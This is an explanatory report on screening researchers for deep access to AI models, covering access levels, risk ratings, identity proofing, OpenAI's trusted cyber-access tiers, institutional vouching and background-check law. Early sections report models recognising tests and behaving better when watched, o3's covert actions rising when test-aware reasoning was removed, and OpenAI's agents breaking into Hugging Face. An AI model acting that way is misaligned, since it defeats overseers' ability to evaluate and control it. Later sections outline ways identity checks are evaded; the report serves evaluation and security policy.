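# Screening researchers for deep access to AI models: identity verification, background checks and security clearance

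## What deep access gives a researcher, and what screening is for

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable AI models closed. Customers send a prompt through a chat window or an application programming interface (API) and get text back. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, stay on the company's servers. Most people never need more than this, but some outside researchers want to read a model's internal workings, retrain it, test versions the company has not released, or hold the weights. Each of these is a form of deep access. Screening covers the checks that a company or a government may run on a person before or during such access, from a look at a passport to a full security clearance.

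Many of the researchers who ask for deep access work for independent evaluators, organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Apollo Research looks for deception, and METR measures how well a model carries out substantial tasks on its own. Government institutes also test models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CyberScoop reports that government researchers received companies' models, training data and classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers).

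For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Researchers who measured what a model could do mostly got by with sampling, which means prompting the model many times and collecting the answers. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model arrives at its answers, needed to inspect and alter its internals. Researchers had dropped some projects because they could not get access to suitable models.

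Bucknall and Trager warned that sampling might not suffice for future models, and two weaknesses of black-box testing, where the tester sees only prompts and answers, now support this warning. The older weakness is that testers cannot try every prompt a user might type, so they can miss a jailbreak (an input that gets past the model's safety training) or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). The newer one is that models can often tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers deleted the passages of written reasoning in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API does not let anyone edit a model's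 reasoning in this way. Reading the reasoning is not enough either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found signs of such unwritten recognition at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for recognition that the model wrote out.

Apollo Research is not a neutral source, since it would receive the access it recommends. But Anthropic, which develops models, has conceded the underlying point. Business Standard reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic had seen its models recognise evaluations and change their behaviour, and that the company thought this could weaken the evidence from such tests. At a minimum, Apollo Research wants the model's raw reasoning, the right to fine-tune it (train it further on data the tester chooses), versions with fewer safeguards, and activations, the internal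 values a model computes on the way to an answer.

When researchers get access also matters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI has since agreed to admit embedded evaluators from four organisations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

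### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these requests into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and a period of time, and includes everything in the level below. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopts these levels. The first two columns of the table below follow Charnock and colleagues' lists, and the last draws on the security risks described in both papers.

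| Level | What a researcher can see | What they can change | What they might carry off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints (snapshots of the model from different points in training), the system prompt, an outline of training data and safeguards | Turn safety classifiers on and off; choose a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse | Hazardous answers; enough output to train an imitation; weaknesses in the safeguards |
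| AL2, grey-box | Log-probabilities (the model's score for each possible next piece of text), classifier responses, detailed evaluation methods | Fine-tune on their own data; alter how the model picks its next word | Clues to the model's size and architecture; working methods for removing safeguards |
| AL3, white-box | All activations and gradients (the signals that steer training), full internal test reports, filter thresholds | Edit activations; fine-tune towards an objective they define | Possibly some of the model's parameters, worked out from what they observe; proprietary training methods |

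Deep access begins at AL1, the lowest level, because AL1 includes unreleased checkpoints and helpful-only versions, which go well past ordinary prompting. Charnock and colleagues do not list the weights even at AL3, whereas Hurel and colleagues include them. For screening, whether access includes the weights may matter more than any step between levels. A company can provide activations and gradients through an API while keeping the weights on its servers, and it can close an account at any time, but it cannot recall weights that someone has downloaded.

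AL3 was also largely a proposal when the paper came out in January 2026, since no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators at least AL1 access for at least 20 working days. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

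### What could go wrong

The RUSI report, which Google funded, draws on individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. In all, 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and civil society took part. Hurel and colleagues identified seven categories of risk. Model theft means acquiring a working copy of a model, by taking its weights or imitating it. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build something similar. Model manipulation covers poisoned data, planted backdoors and deleted safety controls. Safety bypass means getting round a model's safeguards without changing the model. Accidental exposure can happen without an adversary. Credential compromise, where an outsider obtains an evaluator's login, and access persistence, where the login still works after the project has ended, can aggravate any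 of the other risks. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, separately as an outcome.

Hurel and colleagues then rated different kinds of access against each risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism of the threat, and that an attacker without it would find the job significantly harder. "Medium" access helps the attacker meaningfully; "low" access contributes little or indirectly. These are the ratings for the three kinds of access that researchers most often discuss:

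| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Writing to its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
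| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |

The ratings date from May 2026, and Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative". They are based on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents. Few of those incidents involved third-party evaluators, and some of the threats remain hypothetical.

Write access comes out worst, with four high ratings. The reasoning is that a jailbreak lasts for a session, while a change to the model itself persists and reaches everyone who uses it afterwards. This is persuasive if the researcher changes a copy that the company goes on to use. It is much less persuasive if the company provides a separate copy for fine-tuning and deletes it when the project ends, because customers never use the altered model. The researcher still has a model without safeguards for some weeks, which is a real but smaller risk.

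The number of high ratings is also a poor guide to the size of the damage, because the scale measures how much the access helps an attacker, not how bad the result would be. Someone who steals weights also gains permanent write access to them on their own hardware. If the same rows were ranked by worst outcome, the ability to read and copy weights would have to come first, above the right to fine-tune through an API.

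This partly explains why the two papers appear to disagree. Charnock and colleagues think developers can feasibly offer AL2, including fine-tuning, today and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in their most dangerous row. But Charnock and colleagues assume an API, confidentiality agreements and other safeguards, while Hurel and colleagues appear to rate the access before any controls are added.

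Even querying a model carries some risk. The main way to steal a model through queries is distillation, in which someone asks it huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models by abusing an API open to customers. Since any customer can attempt distillation, it is a weak reason to vet researchers in particular. Access to the helpful-only version is a stronger reason, because a malicious evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

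### Whom a check could stop

RUSI's categories describe events, and screening deals in people, so it helps to ask who would be behind each event.

An impostor applies under a false name or claims a university post that does not exist. Hurel and colleagues cite no case of one obtaining deep access, though they also note that developers disclose few incidents of any kind. A thief or spy may be exactly who they claim to be, with a real post and publication record, but intend from the outset to take what they can. The nearest example in the RUSI report is an insider, a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. If the charges are right, either Google missed his intention when it hired him or he formed it later. A check before access could at best catch an intention that already existed.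 Hurel and colleagues still list security screening of personnel among their defences against model theft, alongside technical controls.

An honest researcher who later comes under pressure is harder to picture as a suspect, because there is no wrongdoing to find when they apply. The pressure comes when a creditor, an employer or a foreign government with a hold on their family asks for a favour. The RUSI report has no case of this either. Screeners ask about debts and foreign ties to find what somebody might one day use as leverage, so they will identify many people who would never have given in.

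Carelessness is better documented. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone on the internet, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. Business Insider, which reported the exposure, found no sign of misuse. A criminal-record search probably would not have predicted it. Security training might have helped, and so would giving the contractor access to less material.

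No check on a researcher can stop an outsider who steals that researcher's credentials. In August 2025 Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had stolen the digital tokens that connected Drift, a chatbot from the software firm Salesloft, to its customers' systems, and had used them to take large volumes of customer data. An evaluator's login could also be stolen, however thoroughly the developer had vetted its owner.

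The closest precedent for deep access is a leak. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, a language model still under development. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues, drawing on a letter that two US senators sent to Meta that June, classify the episode as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors and weak protections. That describes Meta's side of the event, but somebody put the files online, and Hurel and colleagues do not establish who, or whether that person was one of the approved researchers. The leak therefore cannot show that better vetting would have caught the person responsible, but it does show that approval alone gives little protection once many people have a copy.

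Suppose that each of *n* recipients independently leaks the weights with the same small probability *p*. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, take a thousand recipients and a probability of one in a thousand each, which gives about a 37% chance that nobody leaks. Screening good enough to halve *p* raises that to about 61%. Cutting the recipients to ten, with no improvement in screening, raises it to 99%.

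A full screening process has five stages. Identity verification establishes that the applicant is who they claim to be. A background check searches records of criminal convictions, past employment, education and sanctions. In the disclosure stage, the applicant reports information that databases often lack, such as foreign funding or a second employer. At adjudication, an official weighs the findings and decides whether to grant access. Monitoring lasts as long as the access does, through repeated record checks and logs of what the person does with the model. The first four stages come before access, so they can only judge the applicant as they are at the time. Monitoring is meant to catch later changes in the researcher's circumstances and, if the logs are good enough, a stranger using the researcher's account.

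## Verifying a researcher's identity

Identity verification comes first because every other check depends on having the right person. A criminal records search under a false name will return somebody else's history or nothing, and an impostor who signs a confidentiality agreement has little to fear from breaking it. Identity verification is also the easiest stage to automate, and AI companies already use it on ordinary customers. Their experience is the best available guide to how it might work for researchers who want deep access.

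### From a passport photo to a login

Security specialists call the process identity proofing, and applicants can often complete it on a phone. They photograph a passport, driving licence or identity card, and software reads the name, date of birth and document number from the picture. Honest applicants can fail at this point, and OpenAI's help page for API customers lists common reasons: an expired document, a blurry or cropped photo, or details that do not match the account.

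Next, the software looks for forgery. It can compare the layout and fonts with genuine documents of the same kind, look for signs that someone has replaced the portrait, and recalculate the check digits at the foot of a passport page. These checks are limited because a good forgery and a real passport may look identical in a photograph. The chip in a modern passport allows a much better test, because the issuing country signs the data on it cryptographically and a phone that reads the chip can detect any alteration.

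An applicant may present a genuine document that belongs to someone else. To rule this out, software compares a selfie taken by the applicant with the portrait on the document. A liveness test, which may involve turning the head, should establish that a living person is in front of the camera. Attackers can try to beat it by showing the camera a deepfake, a synthetic video of the real owner's face, or by bypassing the camera and feeding a video straight into the app, which is called an injection attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added protections against both to the latest revision of its identity guideline.

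Once the company has a name and date of birth, it can check them against government sanctions lists, which name the people and organisations it may not do business with. Many people share a name, and one Arabic or Chinese name can have several spellings in English, so somebody has to review each match. OpenAI was already using Persona, an identity-verification company, for sanctions screening when it introduced document checks for API customers in April 2025, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

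These steps establish who the applicant is at the time of the check. Afterwards the company sees only logins, so it has to tie the proven identity to the account. The strongest common method is a passkey. The researcher's device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the company the public one. At each login the company's server sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key. The browser will only let a passkey sign for the website that registered it, so a fake login page cannot get a signature it can reuse. Some passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through a cloud account, and a thief who takes over that account may get the passkey too. A hardware security key avoids this by keeping the private key on a small physical device that never releases it.

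NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three identity assurance levels (IALs) based on how thoroughly an organisation has verified a person's identity. At IAL1, the lowest, the organisation checks the applicant's basic details against a reliable source and takes some steps to link them to the applicant. IAL2 requires stronger evidence and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant. NIST allows three routes to IAL2, including one without a biometric match, and now accepts a single document if it is of the strongest kind. IAL3 adds an on-site session with a trained agent, who collects a biometric such as a fingerprint or a facial image. A check done entirely on the applicant's own phone therefore cannot reach IAL3.

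NIST grades logins on a separate scale of authentication assurance levels, and a third scale covers federation, where one organisation relies on another's login. The highest authentication level requires a private key that cannot be copied off its device. Identity checks and logins are graded separately because either can fail alone. A company might issue hardware keys to people it never identified, or check a passport carefully and then protect the account with a password the researcher reuses elsewhere.

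### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

The fullest public example of identity checks for restricted AI capabilities is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Filters cannot always tell defenders from attackers, because a request to find vulnerabilities in code may be worded the same way whether it comes from the code's owner or from someone planning an attack. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and had added automated monitors, which could also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex model, proposed relying partly on who was asking.

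The programme controls what a model will answer and does not provide access to weights, activations or gradients. It covers only part of AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale. It is useful here as a test of identity checks that a company could also require for deeper access.

The February pilot offered automated verification to individuals, while teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced additional tiers for customers willing to provide more proof that they were defenders. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

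OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verification changes the models' responses, using a published flaw in React, a widely used web programming library. When a user asked for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 either triggered a block or offered harmless alternatives such as a version scanner. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asked for the exploit to run against a live target, GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local server. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the extra verification mostly changes which requests the model will accept.

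The company reorganised the programme in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, and now calls it Daybreak Access. These are the levels as OpenAI currently describes them:

| Level | Who can have it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Nothing: the usual safeguards apply, and there are no specialised cyber models |
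| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, though not on the flagship Astra models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only, apart from a few exceptions | Fewer refusals on Astra too, and specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Applicants for individual Blue access go through a government ID check, know-your-customer checks like those banks use, and an assessment of signals such as the health of their device. Persona runs the process, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Identity checks can't establish that ability, and assessing it is somewhat at odds with the company's promise in April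 of clear, objective criteria.

OpenAI also announced that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026 to keep their access. Yubico (2026), which sells such keys, gave that as the start date, but OpenAI later gave existing individual members until 1 October. Members must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables password login and codes sent by email or text message. Applicants must finish this set-up before the identity check begins.

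This makes a stolen password useless, but users who lose their keys must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery code, and those who also lose their recovery codes may never get the account back. Organisations can instead go through an intake process with OpenAI, and their own administrators then choose which employees get access. For the most permissive level, OpenAI therefore normally relies on employers to know their own staff.

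### When the check rejects the wrong person

In August 2026, OpenAI stated on its help page that applicants could not retry or appeal a failed verification. The company has since allowed applicants to try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but support staff still cannot overturn a refusal or explain its cause.

In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reported that Persona had accepted his documents but he was still listed as unverified or ineligible on OpenAI's page. A colleague on the same team had passed after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected that an earlier application he had made by mistake, for an organisation, had caused the problem. OpenAI may instead have had a reason to refuse him, but he had no way to find out.

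Another user, in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, described trying to verify an API organisation with a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account in English, so the software reported a mismatch, and the page then locked before the user could submit a passport. Forum complaints don't show how often such failures happen, because people who pass have little reason to post. OpenAI has admitted to a technical problem in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised, and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

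If impostors are rare, most of the people that even a fairly accurate check rejects will be honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are impostors. If the check stops 90% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else, it turns away nine impostors and about 200 honest applicants, so only about one rejection in 23 is correct. This is a strong argument for letting a person review refusals. The argument against explaining refusals is that explanations would teach impostors what to fix. That argument has some force for ordinary customers, whom a company cannot interview one by one, but much less for deep access, where there may be only dozens of applicants and a member of staff could call the university.

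### What Anthropic and Google have asked for

Anthropic took a different approach to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations through an initiative called Project Glasswing. With so few partners, a company can rely on contracts and personal contact, and the partner organisations know who their users are. But competent researchers outside those organisations have no way to apply for access to the model. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which the forum poster above said had approved him instantly, though one user's account is poor evidence of what the programme checks.

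Google has handled requests that come much closer to deep access. In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, but withheld the weights. Researchers had to request them through a form, for non-commercial use only, and the company reserved sole discretion over who received them. Under Trusted Access, a cyber defender who wants fewer refusals now needs a hardware key, while a biologist could obtain AlphaFold 3's weights after a short application. The difference in danger explains some of this, but a hardware key also wouldn't protect the weights once a researcher had downloaded them.

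### Letting institutions vouch for their researchers

A company can also ask a researcher's employer to do the checking. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose this for biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins. They want the company or laboratory that runs the model to focus more on the user, because software that compares a new design with known pathogens will miss a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them, and nobody can reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it will be harmful. Their proposal follows the anti-money-laundering system, in which banks identify their customers and then monitor their transactions.

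In the first of three tiers, a researcher applies through their university, hospital or company. The institution confirms their identity and role and vouches for the project, and the model's host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. A host might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee or receives federal research funding, and set stricter requirements for riskier models. Requirements would be low for small protein models, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open only to institutions with a record of careful oversight. Hosts would refuse anyone on US government exclusion lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws. An independent researcher could find an institution to sponsor them, and the sponsor's reputation would suffer if the researcher misused the tool.

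The second tier screens what the model produces. If a researcher working on influenza vaccines generates something like a viral protein, the software flags it, a reviewer sees that it fits the project, and work continues. The same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer look. The third tier monitors behaviour over months for repeated flags or use that does not fit the stated purpose. In both tiers, a person reviews the evidence before the host suspends anyone. Hosts would also share lists of expelled users to stop offenders from simply moving to another platform.

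Vouching has an advantage over document checks because a laboratory head who has worked with someone for three years knows far more about them than Persona can learn from a passport. An impostor would also have to deceive colleagues who see them every day. The weakness of vouching is that a university gains when its researchers get access, while the harm from a mistake falls mostly on other people. Feldman and colleagues rely on the threat of losing access to correct this incentive. This threat works only if the host can trace misuse back to the institution and is willing to cut off a famous university.

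The proposal also fits deep access less well. Feldman and colleagues can require affiliation because a protein design is of little practical use without a laboratory to test it in, and people with laboratories generally belong to institutions. An interpretability researcher needs only a computer, and a small evaluation non-profit has no biosafety committee to show that it has good oversight. The second and third tiers depend on the model staying with its host. They could work for fine-tuning or access to activations through an API, but not when researchers run the weights on their own machines. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this limit for open-weight models, which their scheme does not cover at all.

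Shared exclusion lists would need particular caution. If OpenAI's faulty verification results had gone into a shared list, people who had done nothing wrong might have lost access everywhere at once. Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to each host, though these would determine whether a mistaken exclusion lasts a week or ends a researcher's career.

### How the wrong person still gets in

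Borrowed or stolen identity documents are harder to catch than forged ones. Someone who agrees to lend their identity can present a genuine passport, pass the face match and liveness test, and then hand over the account. For API customers, OpenAI lets each ID verify only one organisation in 90 days, which slows the sale of verified accounts in bulk but would not stop someone who wanted a single account.

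North Korean computer workers have used such methods on a large scale to obtain remote jobs. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. The US Justice Department said that the scheme had used 68 stolen American identities, deceived 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Employers posted laptops to people they thought were new staff, and Chapman kept many of the laptops running in her house so that the workers abroad appeared to be in the United States. Requiring a hardware key to log in would not necessarily prevent this, because a helper can keep the key plugged into the laptop and touch it whenever the worker abroad needs to log in.

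An interview may not help much either. KnowBe4, a security training company, announced in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker who was using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 noticed when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware. An AI developer that admits evaluators remotely would face the same problem, but it can contact an established researcher's co-authors and former supervisors at addresses it finds for itself, a check that ordinary employers often lack. This check puts new researchers at a disadvantage because they have fewer such contacts.

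An attacker can bypass the identity check by stealing a session that is already logged in. After a successful login, a website gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps the user logged in from page to page. Malware on a researcher's laptop can copy the token, letting a thief use the website as the researcher. A passkey does not prevent this, because the login has already taken place. The thefts from Drift's customers in 2025 also relied on stolen tokens. Programs that call a model through an API usually identify themselves with an API key, which anyone who sees it can copy. Developers can reduce the damage by ending sessions quickly, asking for the hardware key again before any download, and accepting requests only from known networks. OpenAI already requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to put their network addresses on an approved list.

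Finally, no proof of identity exposes a thief or spy who applies under their own name. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Feldman and colleagues admit similar limits against a state that sets up a front institution and an employee who probes a system slowly over months. Against such people, identity verification works mainly as a deterrent, because a company that knows a user's real name can report them to the police. The deterrent is much weaker for someone who plans to leave than for someone with a career and a home in a country whose courts will act.

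Knowing a researcher's name is useful only if the developer can connect it to the misuse. Logs make this possible for an API because they record the account behind each request, but they don't help with weights that several verified people have downloaded. If those copies are identical and one appears on a file-sharing network, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, the developer cannot tell who leaked it. To trace the leak, it would have to mark each copy differently before sharing it, in a way that survives further training and deliberate attempts at removal.

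## Background checks on outside researchers and the laws that limit them

Once a developer knows a researcher's real name, it can search for records under that name. Companies usually pay a screening firm to do this and compile a file of what it finds. The applicant's legal rights over that file depend on where they live and on whether the law treats a request for access like a job application.

### What a commercial check finds and misses

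An American screening firm usually starts by tracing the applicant's Social Security number to a list of past addresses. It uses the addresses to choose which county courts to search, because ordinary private employers have no access to a complete national database of convictions. It may also search federal courts and press reports, and it contacts former employers and universities to confirm job titles, dates and degrees. British employers can ask for a certificate of criminal convictions and confirm the person's recent employment. Screening under British Standard 7858, a code of practice for vetting people who work in secure environments, covers at least five years of a person's history.

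US federal law lets screening firms report a conviction of any age, but they can report most other adverse information for only seven years unless the job pays at least $75,000. California is stricter. Section 1786.18 of its Civil Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, bars firms from reporting convictions more than seven years after the case ended or the person left prison or parole. It also bars them from reporting bankruptcies after ten years. A firm may look further back for an employer if a government regulator explicitly requires it.

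Gaps in coverage matter more than these time limits. A researcher who moved to the United States last year has perhaps one American address, so the firm searches one county and finds nothing. It can order searches abroad, but access to records varies by country. For example, a private company can get a German's criminal record only if that person requests a certificate from the Federal Office of Justice and hands it over.

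Undisclosed ties are even harder to find. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) pointed out that nobody has to declare membership of a foreign government's talent-recruitment programme. A technology company therefore cannot tell whether a new employee draws a second salary from an institute linked to the Chinese military. Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage.

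Record searches also don't reveal intentions. Lyons reports that Linwei Ding, the former Google employee whose case the RUSI report cites, was convicted on fourteen counts. US prosecutors said Ding began copying files in 2022, three years after Google hired him, so a search when he was hired could not have found the thefts.

Background check reports can also be wrong. Section 1786.29 of the California Civil Code requires screening firms to warn on the first page that they do not guarantee the truth of the information, only that they have copied public records accurately. Crimes committed by an identity thief may appear under the victim's name. Commercial checks are best at catching ordinary dishonesty, such as an invented doctorate. This is useful, but a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to send someone with fake credentials of that kind.

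### European and British limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one such basis, but it counts only if the person is free to refuse, and a doctoral student whose thesis depends on fine-tuning access has little freedom to do so. The student could also withdraw consent at any time, and the developer would then have to stop using the data.

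Developers can more safely rely on their legitimate interests. They must name the interest, show that the check is necessary to protect it, and weigh it against the researcher's own interests. Preventing model theft is clearly a legitimate interest, but necessity is harder to show. A developer that provides log-probabilities through an API can limit queries and close the account, so it would struggle to justify searching the researcher's credit history. It could justify a much closer look at someone about to receive the weights. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists some interests, including national security and crime prevention, that developers don't have to weigh against the researcher's, though they must still show that the check is necessary.

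Using criminal records requires more than a lawful basis. Article 10 of the GDPR allows it only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. An EU developer therefore has to find a national law that permits the check, and the researcher's consent is not enough by itself. The EU's Code of Practice includes background checks among its security measures, but the code is voluntary and does not provide this legal authorisation. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lists conditions under which criminal records may be used, including consent. It also counts allegations as criminal-offence data, so a developer that saves news stories about a researcher's arrest must meet one of the same conditions.

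Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company that asks whether a researcher belongs to the Chinese Communist Party is asking for political information. The selfie match described in the previous section also falls under Article 9, and companies usually rely on explicit consent for it. That consent is more convincing if a researcher who refuses can prove their identity another way, such as by showing staff a passport.

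Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision made entirely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a verification company that scores researchers could be making the decision even if a developer's employee clicks "reject" afterwards. Refusing research access may not always be significant enough to trigger the rule, but it could be for someone whose job depends on it. Where an exception allows automated decisions, the company generally has to let the person contest the result and have a human review it. The 2025 Act relaxed the British rule for decisions that do not use special-category data, but kept the rights to human review and to challenge the outcome.

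The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping screening files, but a company may keep personal data only as long as necessary. This usually means deleting the passport scan after the decision and keeping a note of the date and result. Researchers can ask for a copy of their data and, in most cases, find out where the company got it.

Britain also restricts which convictions an employer may see. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence, and the person can then usually treat them as if they had never happened. In England and Wales, a prison sentence of a year or less is spent one year after it ends, and a sentence of between one and four years takes four more years. Longer sentences take seven, although those for some serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences never become spent. The Disclosure and Barring Service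 issues certificates at several levels:

| Certificate | What it shows | Who can ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Unspent convictions and conditional cautions | Anyone, about themselves; an employer may ask to see it |
| Standard | Spent and unspent convictions and cautions, with some old or minor ones filtered out | Organisations filling roles on a legal list of exceptions, such as solicitors and accountants |
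| Enhanced | The same, plus relevant information held by local police | Organisations filling a shorter list of roles, mostly with children or vulnerable adults |

AI research is not on either list, so a British developer can normally ask for only the basic certificate, however sensitive the model. Section 184 of the Data Protection Act makes it a criminal offence to get round this by telling the researcher to request their full police record and hand it over. The offence covers contractors as well as employees.

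### The American rules

In the United States, the main federal law on background checks is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers reports on a person's character and reputation as well as their credit. The U.S. Code's section on *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires an employer to tell the applicant that it may obtain a report, in a document containing only that disclosure, and to get written authorisation. Before rejecting an applicant because of something in the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. It must send another notice after the rejection. The applicant can use the time between the two notices to point out errors, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, but the statute doesn't say how long the employer must wait.

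Discrimination law also limits what employers do with the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that create unjustified barriers for a racial or national group, even if the employer did not intend them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, said in 2012 that employers should reject people over a conviction only if it relates to the job, according to the law firm Taft. But in a June 2026 opinion, the Trump administration's Justice Department concluded that employers need only show that a criminal check is reasonable or useful, or serves a valid business purpose. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC withdrew two of its documents three weeks later, and that former leaders of the agency called the opinion a risk to employers. The risk is real because the opinion does not bind courts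 and rejected applicants can still sue.

Developers can't use export controls as a reason to reserve jobs for US citizens. The Justice Department (2024) states that the two main sets of export rules contain no hiring requirements. Federal immigration law generally prohibits hiring discrimination by citizenship status or national origin, although the protection for citizenship status doesn't cover people on temporary visas.

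California's own rules matter because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Under the Fair Chance Act, most employers cannot ask about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. Before withdrawing the offer because of a conviction, they must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. They must also notify the applicant in writing, allow at least five business days for a response, and send a second notice if they still decide to withdraw the offer. California also generally bars employers from using credit reports, with an exception for jobs that involve access to trade secrets, which might cover work on a model's internals. Since October 2025, the state has applied a disparate-impact test to software that makes or assists employment decisions, according to the National Law Review, so Californian employers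 remain subject to that test despite the federal retreat.

The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) is the California law that has caused the most argument. It covers reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life obtained "through any means" (section 1786.2). Like the FCRA, it requires the employer to provide a separate disclosure and get written authorisation. Section 1786.16 also requires the employer to name the screening firm and describe the scope of the inquiry. The form must include a box that applicants can tick to receive a copy of the report within three business days. The FCRA requires employers to send a copy only to applicants they are about to reject, whereas ICRAA also gives accepted applicants the right to one.

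ICRAA also makes continuous vetting harder. According to Legal Aid at Work, an employer must get new written consent for each later check, unless it suspects misconduct. A 2019 California bill would have let one authorisation cover repeated reports, but section 1786.16 still contained no such provision in May 2025.

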